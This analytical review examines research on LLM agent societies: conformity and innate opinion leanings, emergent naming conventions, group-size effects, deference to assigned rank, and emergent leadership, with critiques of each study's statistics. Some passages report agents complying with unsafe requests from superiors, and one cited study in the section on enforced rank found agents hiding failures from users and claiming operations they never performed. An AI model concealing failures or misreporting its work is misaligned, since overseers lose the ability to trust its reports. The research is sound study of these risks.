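Every bias value is positive, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that all four models prefer the environmental side. But they measured this "innate" bias after the persuasion, and every community had a researcher, so an environmental average after environmental speeches may reflect the speeches. The positive values after economic speeches are better evidence of an innate preference, provided the community started at 4.

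GPT-4o's agents finished at an average of 5.6 after the emotional environmental appeals, having moved 1.3 points on average. A group's average cannot move further than its members moved on average, so these agents must have started at about 4.3 or higher (at least 4.2, allowing for rounding). Either the preset stances leaned towards the environment, or the starting values came from an opening questionnaire that already reflected the model's leaning. Gemini's agents hardly moved, so if all four models started from the same stances, the starting average was between 4.2 and 4.4.

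Gemini shows no clear leaning beyond the starting point. Qwen shows little, except that emotional economic appeals left its agents more pro-environment than either environmental strategy did. Llama's agents ended above the starting range under all four strategies. GPT-4o's average stayed about the same after economic argument but rose by more than a point after environmental argument. This difference is the study's best evidence of an endogenous stance, although weaker economic speeches could also have produced it.

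The paper's most striking number is GPT-4o's 40% decoupling rate, the share of all agents that changed stance despite distrusting the speaker. Zhang and colleagues say that advanced models "hypocritically" change stance without trust, while smaller models need trust first. This contrast does not hold up, partly because the rate divides by all agents, including those that never moved. Gemini's 10% under emotional economic appeals is three agents out of thirty. Its exact sensitivity was 0.13, or four points of movement across the whole community, so at most four agents moved a full point, and at least three quarters of those that did distrusted the speaker. For GPT-4o, twelve agents moved despite distrust, but anywhere from twelve to thirty may have moved in total, so the share among movers could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and Gemini's may well be higher.

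The measure also doesn't account for the direction of movement. If the speaker in the invented case was arguing for growth, the first agent distrusted the speaker and moved the other way. That behaviour is consistent, but it counts as decoupled. This probably matters for GPT-4o, whose agents moved 1.1 points on average under emotional economic appeals while the group's mean barely changed. If the starting average was 4.2 to 4.4, that means roughly half of the movement was away from the speaker's side.

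The small models don't support the contrast either. Llama's mean trust under the same strategy was 6.87 out of 7, which leaves room for at most one agent with a rating of 3 or lower, so we can't tell from its 0% rate how Llama's agents behave when they distrust someone. Qwen, which is the same size, did have a few decoupled agents. GPT-4o's rate was high under only one strategy, and under the other three it was lower than Gemini's.

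### When a majority outweighs the leaning

The incinerator study cannot separate the effect of a model's leaning from the effect of other agents' opinions, because once some neutral residents had joined the ten advocates, the rest were hearing from a growing majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* by removing the human persuader and setting the starting majority themselves.

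In the experiment, fifty agents on the same model each hold one of two opinions. The software picks an agent at random, shows it everyone else's opinion and prompts it to choose which one it supports. Agents keep no memory of earlier steps. The state of the group is m = (Nₐ − N_b)/N, the number of agents holding opinion a minus the number holding b, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity.

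On "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels", groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up favouring renewable energy, even when they started with a large majority for fossil fuels. This is clearer evidence of an overriding environmental leaning than the incinerator study, though it comes from a different model and a much less detailed question. On "gender self-identification" versus "biological sex classification", the same model settled on self-identification from an even split. When 15 agents started on self-identification and 35 on biological sex classification, some runs went each way. When the split was 5 to 45, virtually all runs ended on biological sex classification. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents did not lock into the position they leaned against on this pair.

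De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fits the choices of nine models on 100 opinion pairs well in almost all cases. The probability that an agent picks opinion a is

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here h is the leaning, positive if the model favours a, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1.

With β = 2 and a mild leaning of h = 0.1, an agent has a 60% chance of picking a when the group is evenly split, but a 6% chance when only five of the fifty agents hold a (m = −0.8). That 6% is less than the 10% of agents who hold a, so the minority shrinks and most of the group stays with the option the agents lean against. With h = 0.5, the chance at the same split is 23%, and the minority grows until it becomes the majority.

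Physicists know the same equation from a model of magnets, and its solution gives the boundary between the two outcomes. A majority against the leaning can persist only if β is above 1 and the leaning is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is 0.27 for β = 2. More than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs fell inside this region, as did 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavours, using twenty opinion pairs for each model. It correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

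A group can also stay in such a state after the pressure that produced it has gone. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents that favoured gender self-identification, added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and later withdrew them. The group moved to the other side and stayed there. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a group, but this example needed 35, which was 41% of the combined population.

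### A preference that appears only with a history

De Marzo's agents had no memory. When agents remember their encounters, a group can develop a strong preference that its members do not show at first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game, in which paired agents try to pick the same word. They used 24 agents, each remembering its last five encounters. With ten letters to choose from, three of the four models settled on a shared letter by round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

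Sometimes the winning letter reflects a preference that individual agents already had. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, each overwhelmingly preferred A from the start, and the population settled on A. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with an empty memory picked each about equally often. The table shows how often they picked M, how often the population then settled on it, and how many committed agents it took to overturn an established convention.

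| Model | First choices of M | Runs settling on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias for all four models. The evidence for Claude on this pair is weak, because forty fair coin tosses would give a split of 26 to 14 or more uneven about 8% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Llama models' results.

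The bias builds up in the first few encounters. A Llama 3.1 agent that matches its partner almost always repeats the word, and one that fails to match almost always switches, whichever word it played. A preference for M appears after two failures. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M picks M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history picks Q only 45.1% of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the model treated the words alike. Across the most likely histories, agents pick M 56.3% of the time by their third encounter. Other agents then meet M more often, match on it more often and repeat it.

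Flint Ashery and colleagues describe these agents as unbiased when tested in isolation. That is true of an agent with an empty memory, but the 84.8% and 45.1% also measure how a single agent responds to a given prompt. A tester who supplied the right histories could find the asymmetry without running a population. The population determines which histories occur and how often, and therefore which of the model's many small asymmetries matter.

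Training remains a possible source of those asymmetries. In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the bias differs between models, but this is weak evidence against training, because the models' training differs too. Their tests with random six-character strings are more persuasive. Populations still favoured one string over the other, and ordinary text is unlikely to teach such a preference. A version of Llama 3.1 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant also developed a bias by its second encounter, so that training cannot be the only cause.

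### How many dissenters it takes

The last two columns of the table come from a test of established conventions. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a population whose memories contained only one word, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that made the whole population switch, within 30 rounds for most models.

In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the group's convention, and in theoretical models the threshold is between 10% and 40%. For the LLM agents it ranged from 2% to 67%. The extremes are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 populations had 48 agents with a memory of three encounters, and the experimenters ran each of those tests only three times. But the threshold also varies within a single model. Moving a Llama 3.1 population from M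 to Q took ten committed agents out of 24, while populations that started on Q moved to M without any.

LLM agents therefore have no general tipping point. The number of dissenters needed to change the group's position depends on whether they push with the model's leaning or against it. A company that tests its agents' resistance to manipulation with one false message may get a reassuring result that does not hold for the opposite message.

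### What changes with group size

Most of these experiments used a few dozen agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number from two to many thousands. Running that many language models would cost too much, so they used a shortcut. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories:

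1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365.

An agent's history contains zero to five remembered encounters, each with four possible results. For every possible history, Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word in a table. Simulated agents draw their choices from this table, so the simulation needs no further calls to the model. In smaller populations, its results closely matched runs with the real models.

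They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on eleven word pairs with social associations, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had. In other cases, agents that were neutral individually became biased as a population. GPT-4o populations, for example, favoured "African" over "White". Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

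The direction can also differ between models whose agents have similar preferences when tested alone. Individual preferences between "her" and "his" were nearly identical across the four models, yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". The experiments tested which word wins in a matching game, not how the agents would treat people in any of these groups. Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" narrowly, to mean a collective outcome that departs from individual preferences, whether or not anyone would object to it.

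Larger populations were more predictable because chance matters less as a group grows. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 0.599 with three agents, 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with a hundred and 1.00 with a thousand. If ten neutral agents make their first choice at random, the share picking one word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a thousand agents. An early accident in a small group can therefore put the disfavoured word so far ahead that everyone adopts it, while in a large group the small asymmetries in how agents respond to their histories have time to accumulate and decide the outcome.

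For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the random encounters with an equation for the share xₖ of agents that have history k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term represents agents that lose history k through a new encounter, and the second represents agents that acquire it. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting one with history j. The equation is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same result. For most combinations of model and word pair, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word is stable but populations that start with empty memories settle on the favoured one.

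The supplement to the paper's 2025 preprint shows that complete agreement can last only if an agent whose memory contains only the agreed word always repeats it. This helps to explain why Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q. In the earlier naming-game data, Llama 3.1 agents with two successes on M switched to Q 0.1% of the time, while those with two successes on Q switched to M 1.1% of the time. Agents in agreement on Q therefore switched away from it about ten times as often, and the agents' other responses then favoured M.

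The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two agents are enough for Llama on "short" and "tall", while Qwen's results on "Black" and "White" are still somewhat random at around ten thousand. Large Llama populations never agree on "old" and "young" or on "less" and "more". A developer therefore cannot rely on a small pilot. Someone who ran ten GPT-4o agents a few times on "White" and "African" could easily see both words win and conclude that the system has no fixed preference, even though a thousand agents would settle on the same word every time.

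The matching game is much simpler than a working team. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short written reasons for their choices, neutral agents still produced biased populations, and the bias grew with population size, but they have not yet established whether groups also overturn individual preferences in that version. Every population also ran on a single model, and any agent could meet any other. In a mixed population, Qwen agents that drift towards "her" would meet GPT-4o agents that drift towards "his", and which word the population would adopt cannot be predicted from the single-model results.

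## When agents defer to assigned rank

The agents in the naming game and the opinion groups all had equal standing, so those experiments cannot show the effect of a title. Other experiments give agents unequal ranks, and in most of them rank has some effect, although the café owner's title did not keep her at the centre of attention. The size of the effect depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and whether the experiment measures changes of opinion, obedience to orders or something else.

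### One exchange between a senior and a junior

In Barkett's film-review experiment, two model instances rate the same review from 0 to 1. Each learns its partner's status before seeing the partner's rating, and may then revise its own. The prompt for the second rating states that they may consider their partner's judgement and that accuracy matters more than consistency. Every trial uses fresh instances, so no pair has a shared history.

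In the unequal conditions, one agent is a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Some pairs are two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Others combine it with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which Barkett treats as the weaker model. The table gives the share of trials in which each model moved towards its partner's rating. The thesis describes a plan for 50 trials per condition in its methods chapter but reports about 500 in its results.

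| Pair | Status of each | First model defers | Second model defers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and nano | senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| Nano and nano | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | none given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

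The top two rows are good evidence that a status description in a prompt can determine whose view prevails. The two copies differ only in their prompts, and the gap between them almost disappears when both have equal status.

### Does capability outweigh a title?

Barkett concludes from the other four rows that capability affects deference more than status does. GPT-3.5 defers about 78% of the time as an equal, compared with 44% for a copy of GPT-4.1-nano, and a senior title hardly changes that. He suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable.

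The table doesn't fit this explanation well. GPT-4.1-nano also defers about 76% of the time when its equal partner is GPT-3.5, compared with 42.5% when paired with a copy of itself. If it were judging capability, it should defer less to the weaker model. Each model also seems to have little basis for judging its partner, since the prompts in the thesis never name the partner's model and each agent sees only one number from the other.

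A simpler explanation is that mixed pairs disagree more often. If both models first give a review 0.8, neither can move towards the other, so the trial counts as no deference. This will happen often with two copies of the same model and less often with two different models.

Barkett's confidence intervals support this explanation. For mixed pairs with equal status, the interval for the difference in deference is 3 points wide, from 0.8 to 3.8. It would be about 11 points wide if the two models had moved independently. The narrow interval implies that either both models moved or neither did in roughly 97% of trials. The same calculation gives about 98% for two copies with equal status. When neither moved, the most likely reason is that their first ratings already matched. If so, equals nearly always give way when they disagree, whichever model they run on, and the "capability effect" mostly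 reflects how often they disagreed in the first place.

The senior title still has an effect after this correction, because both members of a pair face the same disagreements. The effect even looks stronger. The junior copy of GPT-4.1-nano moved in 59.2% of trials, so the pair must have disagreed in at least that many. The senior moved in 24.1% of trials, which is at most 41% of the disagreements. Against a junior GPT-3.5, the senior moved in at most 48% of the disagreements.

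GPT-3.5 hardly responded to the senior title. This may be why reversing the ranks failed, and the explanation doesn't require either model to judge capability. Barkett never tested this by pairing GPT-3.5 with a copy of itself. If a senior GPT-3.5 still gives way to a junior copy, the model ignores titles of this kind, but if it holds its position, the partner's capability may matter.

The results also come from only two small models from one company, both well behind today's systems, and from pairs of agents that exchange a single number about a subjective question. The measure counts a tiny concession the same as a complete change of mind.

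### Which words carry rank

An earlier pilot gave the agents only credentials and descriptions of expertise, such as a PhD and years of experience. The gap in deference was 6 points (p = 0.23), which was not a clear effect. Barkett then rewrote the descriptions to state who led the team and whose "judgment takes precedence", and the gap rose to 35 points. He suggests that models treat a CV as information and a statement about precedence as an instruction.

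That is plausible, since developers train models to follow instructions. But the rewrite added a title and an instruction together, so the result doesn't show whether the title would have worked alone. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a title alone. Two agents discuss over 12 turns which of two texts is better, a question with no definite answer. An agent called "General Public" speaks first. The other agent has one of nine role names, and the rest of the instructions stay the same. Three names indicate a formal position (judge, foreman, management), three indicate personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and three indicate expertise (specialist, expert, attorney).

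Choi and colleagues compared the General Public agent's choice at several points with its titled partner's choice at turn 2. They conclude that formal position has less influence than expertise or respect. The GPT-4o results support this. On one set of texts, agreement with the titled agent rose between turns 1 and 4 by an average of 1.6 points for formal positions, 8.4 for respected roles and 7.9 for experts, according to the paper's table. For DeepSeek R1, it rose by 8 to 12 points for all three kinds, with no consistent advantage for expertise. DeepSeek's agents also agreed so often at the start that there was little room for a difference to appear.

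Agents converge even without titles, so rising agreement alone does not show deference to a title. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's label. With GPT-4o and no title, agreement rose from 91.3% to 98.8% by turn 4.

An untitled second agent agreed with the opening speaker's choice 91.3% of the time. When it had a title, the rate usually fell to between 54% and 74%. Choi and colleagues infer that authority works mainly because titled agents keep their positions while untitled agents remain flexible. Some of the drop may have another cause, since titled GPT-4o agents often rated the two texts equally, which counts as disagreeing with a partner that chose one. The drop was smaller for DeepSeek and absent on one of its two sets of texts.

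Even so, the pattern matches Barkett's, where the senior title made GPT-4.1-nano much less likely to change its rating. The effect on the junior copy, whose deference rose from 44% to 59%, is less certain because the status descriptions were already in the prompts when the models gave their first ratings. The senior and junior copies therefore started from different prompts and may simply have disagreed more often.

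When a title mainly affects the agent that holds it, the problem differs from blind obedience. In the software team, the manager agent might dismiss a tester's correct warning because the manager's prompt describes it as the senior expert. Rewording that prompt might help, but removing the manager's title from the other agents' prompts would not.

### Guards and prisoners

Earlier experiments on rank adapted famous human studies of obedience and abuse. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues that gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the personas of participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the simulation, the models followed an authority's instructions to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, as many of Milgram's participants believed they were doing. The training-data objection is particularly strong here because the models were probably trained on many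 accounts of the original experiment.

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) based their experiment on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which college students played guards and prisoners. One agent played a guard and another a prisoner. The prisoner tried either to get an extra hour of yard time or to escape, while the guard always tried to maintain order and control. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers also varied the agents' personalities, whether the prompt mentioned the research and the Stanford study, and whether it warned of abusive language. With five models, these variations produced 200 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one ten times, for a total of 2,000 conversations.

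Many agents could not keep their roles. They spoke out of turn, or the prisoner began speaking as the guard. Mistral2 failed in 90.5% of its conversations and Mixtral in 72.75%, so Campedelli and colleagues excluded both. Orca2 failed in 37%, Llama 3 in 13.25% and Command-r in 1.5%. A rank cannot have a stable effect if the agents lose track of who holds it. These were 2024 models, however, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

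The prisoner's goal had the largest effect on persuasion. With Llama 3, the guard granted yard time in 65% of the valid conversations but allowed an escape in only 3%. Most escapes failed because the prisoner never tried to persuade the guard, which happened in 91% of those conversations. Across all three remaining models, prisoners who did try had about nine times higher odds of success when they wanted yard time than when they wanted to escape. An abusive guard reduced the odds of success by more than three quarters compared with a guard whose personality the prompt left blank. A respectful guard facing a peaceful prisoner roughly tripled them.

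Antisocial behaviour depended mainly on the guard's personality and hardly at all on the prisoner's goal. An abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points, a respectful guard lowered it by 12, and a rebellious prisoner raised it by about 10. Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a specified personality, which Campedelli and colleagues attribute to the roles. But the guard still had instructions to maintain control, and a prison setting can prompt hostility from a model even without a rank order. Telling the agents about the research and the risks made little difference, although models may recognise the Stanford prison experiment without being told.

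The study shows that roles and personalities affect how agents treat each other. But the two agents never had equal rank, so the study can't show how much of the prisoner's deference was due to the guard's higher rank.

### Refusing a harmful order

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) compares conversations in which the higher-ranked agent makes the request with the same kinds of conversation in which the lower-ranked agent makes it. The study used 14 pairs of occupations, such as principal and teacher or lead developer and junior developer, and tested six models, the newest being GPT-5.

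In one task, an agent asked its partner for something unsafe. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from a superior and 5.2% from a subordinate. The rates were 9.8% and 6.1% for GPT-4.1, and 11.5% and 8.1% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In the other task, one agent tried to change the other's opinion. With GPT-5, superiors succeeded 18.2% of the time and subordinates 15.7%. With Qwen, the rates were 30.9% and 25.0%.

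All six models showed a gap in the same direction on both tasks, but the gaps were small. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, and human annotators agreed with it in only about four out of five cases. A judge biased toward rating a principal's arguments as more persuasive than a teacher's could create a consistent gap, though random errors would not.

These results illustrate why a refusal is poor evidence that a hierarchy has dissolved. GPT-5 refused nearly 93% of its superiors' unsafe requests. Someone who counted only those refusals might conclude that rank had no hold on it, yet it refused subordinates slightly more often. The relevant quantity is the difference in compliance when only the requester's rank changes:

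rank effect = P(complies | request from a superior) − P(complies | same request from a subordinate).

For GPT-5 this is 7.4 − 5.2 = 2.2 percentage points. The refusals probably come from safety training that applies regardless of who gives the order. A tester on a software team might refuse its manager's order to delete records of a security fault, but still accept the manager's authority and follow its instructions the next morning on which module to check first. If a tester never refuses anything but treats the manager's instructions exactly like a programmer's, it has no effective superior.

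Harmless orders that conflict are therefore a better test than harmful ones. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 853 tasks in which instructions from sources with up to 12 levels of privilege contradict each other. They point out that the usual approach assumes a small fixed set of levels, typically fewer than five, with the developer's system message above the user's, for example. Under that approach, a manager agent and a programmer agent may have the same level of privilege, with only a line in the prompt ranking one above the other.

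A comparison between superiors and subordinates should also include peers, because language models often give in when anyone disagrees with them. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a test in which a superior, a colleague of equal rank and a client each challenge the same audit judgement without offering new evidence. If an agent yields equally to all three, it is not deferring to rank.

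Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by describing it in the prompt and asking the models not to show it. GPT-5's compliance with unsafe requests fell to 0.3% for superiors and 0.2% for subordinates. But the rate at which either group could persuade it also fell to below 2%, which would do more harm than good in a team whose members need to correct each other's mistakes. The smaller models changed much less.

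### Rank with power behind it

In all of these experiments, the superior has no power to enforce its wishes. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave one agent that power through the rules of a game. The five agents play a common-pot game like that of Muralidharan and colleagues, with 20 tokens each per round. The manager sees what each agent gave, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker three.

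Without a manager, Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases and Qwen Plus agents never did. With one, the figures rose to 100% for Grok and 56–76% for Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to enforcement, but the managed agents could also talk to each other, unlike those in the baseline groups. In a separate experiment with no manager, communication alone raised Grok to about 95% and Qwen to 62%. The manager may therefore have added only about 5 percentage points for Grok and at most 14, possibly none, for Qwen.

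Groups that mixed several models give a fairer comparison because their members could talk both with and without an elected manager. With a manager, all six mixtures reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen and half a point lower in the one that didn't. Enforced power seems to matter mainly when some members would otherwise stop contributing.

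Qwen agents working under a manager still broke between 13% and 33% of their promises to contribute. No version of the game had a manager with a title but no budget for punishments and rewards, so it is unclear how much of the effect a title alone would produce.

Agents can also appear obedient while reporting dishonestly when their superior is a person. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) introduced faults into agents' working environments and found that some agents hid their failures from the user or claimed to have completed operations they never performed, even though the users had given only benign instructions. A manager agent that relies on its programmers' reports could face the same problem while every programmer appears to follow orders.

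### Why the café gave a different result

These findings are compatible with the café study, which counted messages, because an agent's rating can prevail in a disagreement even if that agent doesn't receive the most messages. In the software team, the second programmer's proposal might attract most of the discussion while the tester still adjusts its estimate of the release date towards the manager's. The manager would then appear to have lost its position if researchers counted messages, but not if they counted revised estimates.

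Agents can follow an assigned hierarchy when they request help but bypass it when they give help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied teams in which agents owned different resources and sometimes needed a change to something another agent owned. When prompts told the agents to send such requests only to an administrator, they stopped asking the owners directly. But owners who saw a request in the shared channel still carried it out without waiting for the administrator.

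The prompts were also worded differently. Eleanor had only a job title, and credentials alone had no clear effect in Barkett's pilot. Anthropic also found in game-development experiments that adding a "CEO hierarchy" prompt "did not make much difference", according to *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026).

Time may be another reason, since Barkett's agents met once, with their ranks freshly stated, while the café ran for 75 steps and its conversation soon grew longer than the original instructions. Vijjini and colleagues found only slight weakening over 15 turns. The gap in GPT-5's compliance with unsafe requests fell from 2.2 points at turn 5 to 2.1 at turn 15, and Qwen's fell from 3.4 to 3.2. But 15 turns between two agents is a mild test, because little history accumulates and no third agent can gain a following. Repeating the film-review task every ten steps during a long group conversation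 would show whether a senior agent's advantage fades and, if so, whether the attention the agent receives fades at the same time.

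## How new leaders and ranks arise

A title can make an agent harder to persuade, but Mason and Jonas gained rank in the café without one. Ranks also appear among agents that start as equals. An agent's rank may come from its own actions, the speaking order, the rules of the simulation or luck at the start, and these causes are often hard to separate in experiments.

### Leading by making proposals

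An agent that proposes how to split the work gives the others something to accept, amend or reject. Deciding which options a group considers is called agenda control. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for it in a simulated village of 18 agents, most often running on DeepSeek-V3. Two clans had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. The agents produced three goods over 30 rounds. In the symmetric condition, every group started with the same skills, while in the complementary condition, each group was best at a different good. Each condition had five runs.

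Every round has four phases:

1. The software forms communities. Each agent keeps a rating from 1 to 5 of its closeness to every other agent. The software links pairs at random, with an average probability of 55% if both ratings are 5 and 15% if both are 1. A clustering algorithm then divides this network into communities.
2. The members of each community deliberate twice. An agent may make a short speech, states its own labour plan and may suggest plans for up to three others.
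3. Each agent decides alone how to divide its labour among the goods. Nobody has to follow a suggestion.
4. The software calculates what each agent produced, pools it within the community and shares it out according to the agents' preferences. The agents then judge one another's conduct and update their ratings, which influence the next round's communities.

Ji and colleagues conclude that authority comes from setting the agenda. They scored an agent's "decision authority" by how closely the others' final labour plans matched what it had proposed to them, then estimated which characteristics were associated with a high score. An agent one standard deviation above average in proposals to others scored 0.820 standard deviations higher in authority in the symmetric condition and 0.780 higher in the complementary one. The coefficients for accumulated utility, the nearest thing to wealth in the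 village, were 0.096 and 0.161 respectively, and those for communication were 0.046 and −0.005. None of these last four coefficients differed reliably from zero.

The study measured communication by having a separate language model score each speech from 0 to 10 for complexity and information content. Elaborate speeches did not bring authority, but the study did not test whether talking more often does.

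### What the authority score measures

Part of the link between proposals and authority is built into the definition. An agent that proposes nothing to others has an authority of zero. For the rest, the score falls as the distance between proposals and final plans grows. The printed formula has no upper limit, but Ji and colleagues describe a score that approaches 1 for a perfect match, so the intended version is probably

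authority = 1 / (1 + w Σ d²), with w = 1 + 1/k.

Here k is the number of proposals the agent made to others, and d² is the squared distance between a proposal and the plan its recipient finally chose.

If an agent suggests that a neighbour spend 60% of its labour on grain, 20% on tools and 20% on cloth, and the neighbour chooses 50%, 30% and 20%, then d² = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, w = 2, and the score is 1/1.04 = 0.96. If the agent suggests only grain and the neighbour makes only tools, d² = 2 and the score is 1/5 = 0.20. An agent whose single proposal fails this completely still has more "authority" than one that proposed nothing.

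Making more proposals does not in itself raise the score. Three proposals that each miss by 0.02 give 1/1.08 = 0.93, slightly less than one such proposal would give. If this reading of the formula is right, the large coefficients probably come mostly from the gap between agents that made proposals and agents that made none. The coefficients are also based on only 540 observations, which is one per agent per round for either a single run or an average of the five runs.

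A close match doesn't show influence either. An agent that tells the village's keenest grain grower to grow grain will score well without changing what that agent does. Because agents state their plans during the deliberation, the existing data would allow a better measure, which could count a proposal as influential only if the recipient moved from its stated plan towards the proposal. Barkett measured deference on film reviews in much the same way. Agenda control remains a plausible explanation of how leaders arise, and it fits Mason's talk of frameworks in the café, but these coefficients are weak evidence for it.

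### Clans and social reasoning

The evidence for clan-based authority is fragile. In the symmetric condition, giving other community members high closeness ratings was more strongly associated with authority among clan members than among unaligned agents. The coefficient for this interaction was 0.603, but it fell to 0.114, too small to distinguish from zero, when Ji and colleagues controlled for the number of proposals. Clan members that gave high ratings therefore seem to have had more authority because they proposed more. The complementary condition showed no such effect, and a separate analysis of the symmetric condition with the same model gives a coefficient of only 0.070.

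The researchers assigned the families, the starting ratings and a "kinship protection floor", presumably a minimum rating between relatives. Because ratings shape the communities, relatives had more chances to make proposals to each other. Only 6.9% of proposals went from one clan to the other, whereas about 24% would have done so if agents had picked recipients at random from the whole village. Some of that gap must be due to which agents were in the same community.

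In the symmetric condition, both clans had six members and equal skills, but one ended with an average utility of 51.0 and the other with 42.4, about the same as the unaligned agents. Clan membership can't explain the difference between the clans, which may be due to chance or the order in which the agents acted.

Ji and colleagues also removed the three parts of the agents that handle social reasoning. One has an agent rate others' actions on five emotional scales, another has it judge their conduct morally, and the third stores the closeness ratings. With all three removed, DeepSeek agents specialised just as much, but their average authority fell from 0.186 to 0.056. Ji and colleagues infer that the village's social structure depends on these parts.

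The scoring rule could explain DeepSeek's drop in authority more simply, because the share of its proposals aimed at other agents fell from 44% to 14%, almost the same proportional drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is better evidence that assessing neighbours has an effect, because its average authority fell from 0.382 to 0.234 while the share of proposals aimed at others hardly changed. An agent that has just assessed its neighbours may make suggestions that suit them better. The GPT-4o-mini results add no further evidence because the figures in this comparison are identical to DeepSeek's to the last digit, which is very unlikely for two different models.

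Agents that adjusted their work to fit the community's needs gained no measurable authority in the symmetric condition and very little in the complementary one. In the software team, for example, the tester might quietly fill the gaps in the second programmer's plan. The others would see that the plan worked and turn to the second programmer for the next one.

### Teams that choose their own roles

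In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let agents decide what to contribute to a task. The paper reports more than 25,000 task runs, although the experiments it lists add up to 20,810. They covered eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents, and eight protocols, which are rules about who acts when and what each agent can see. The table shows a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, using the four protocols for which the paper gives detailed results. Another language model scored the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

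| Protocol | What an agent knows before it starts work | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that one central agent has given it | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The roles that all agents say they intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in previous tasks | 0.503 |

The Sequential protocol did best, scoring 44% higher than Shared. In a larger test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on multi-stage planning tasks, it scored 0.875, 14% higher than the Coordinator protocol's 0.767. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the difference was about 12%. The tasks were synthetic, and no human checked the scores.

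Agents under the Sequential protocol did not settle into permanent roles. The 16 Claude agents used 115 different role names in ten tasks, and groups of eight agents produced 5,006 names across the experiments. These counts exaggerate the variety, since "security reviewer" and "security auditor" would count as two roles. Still, they suggest that agents with no assigned role tend to name one that suits the task, so a high position in one task may not carry over to the next.

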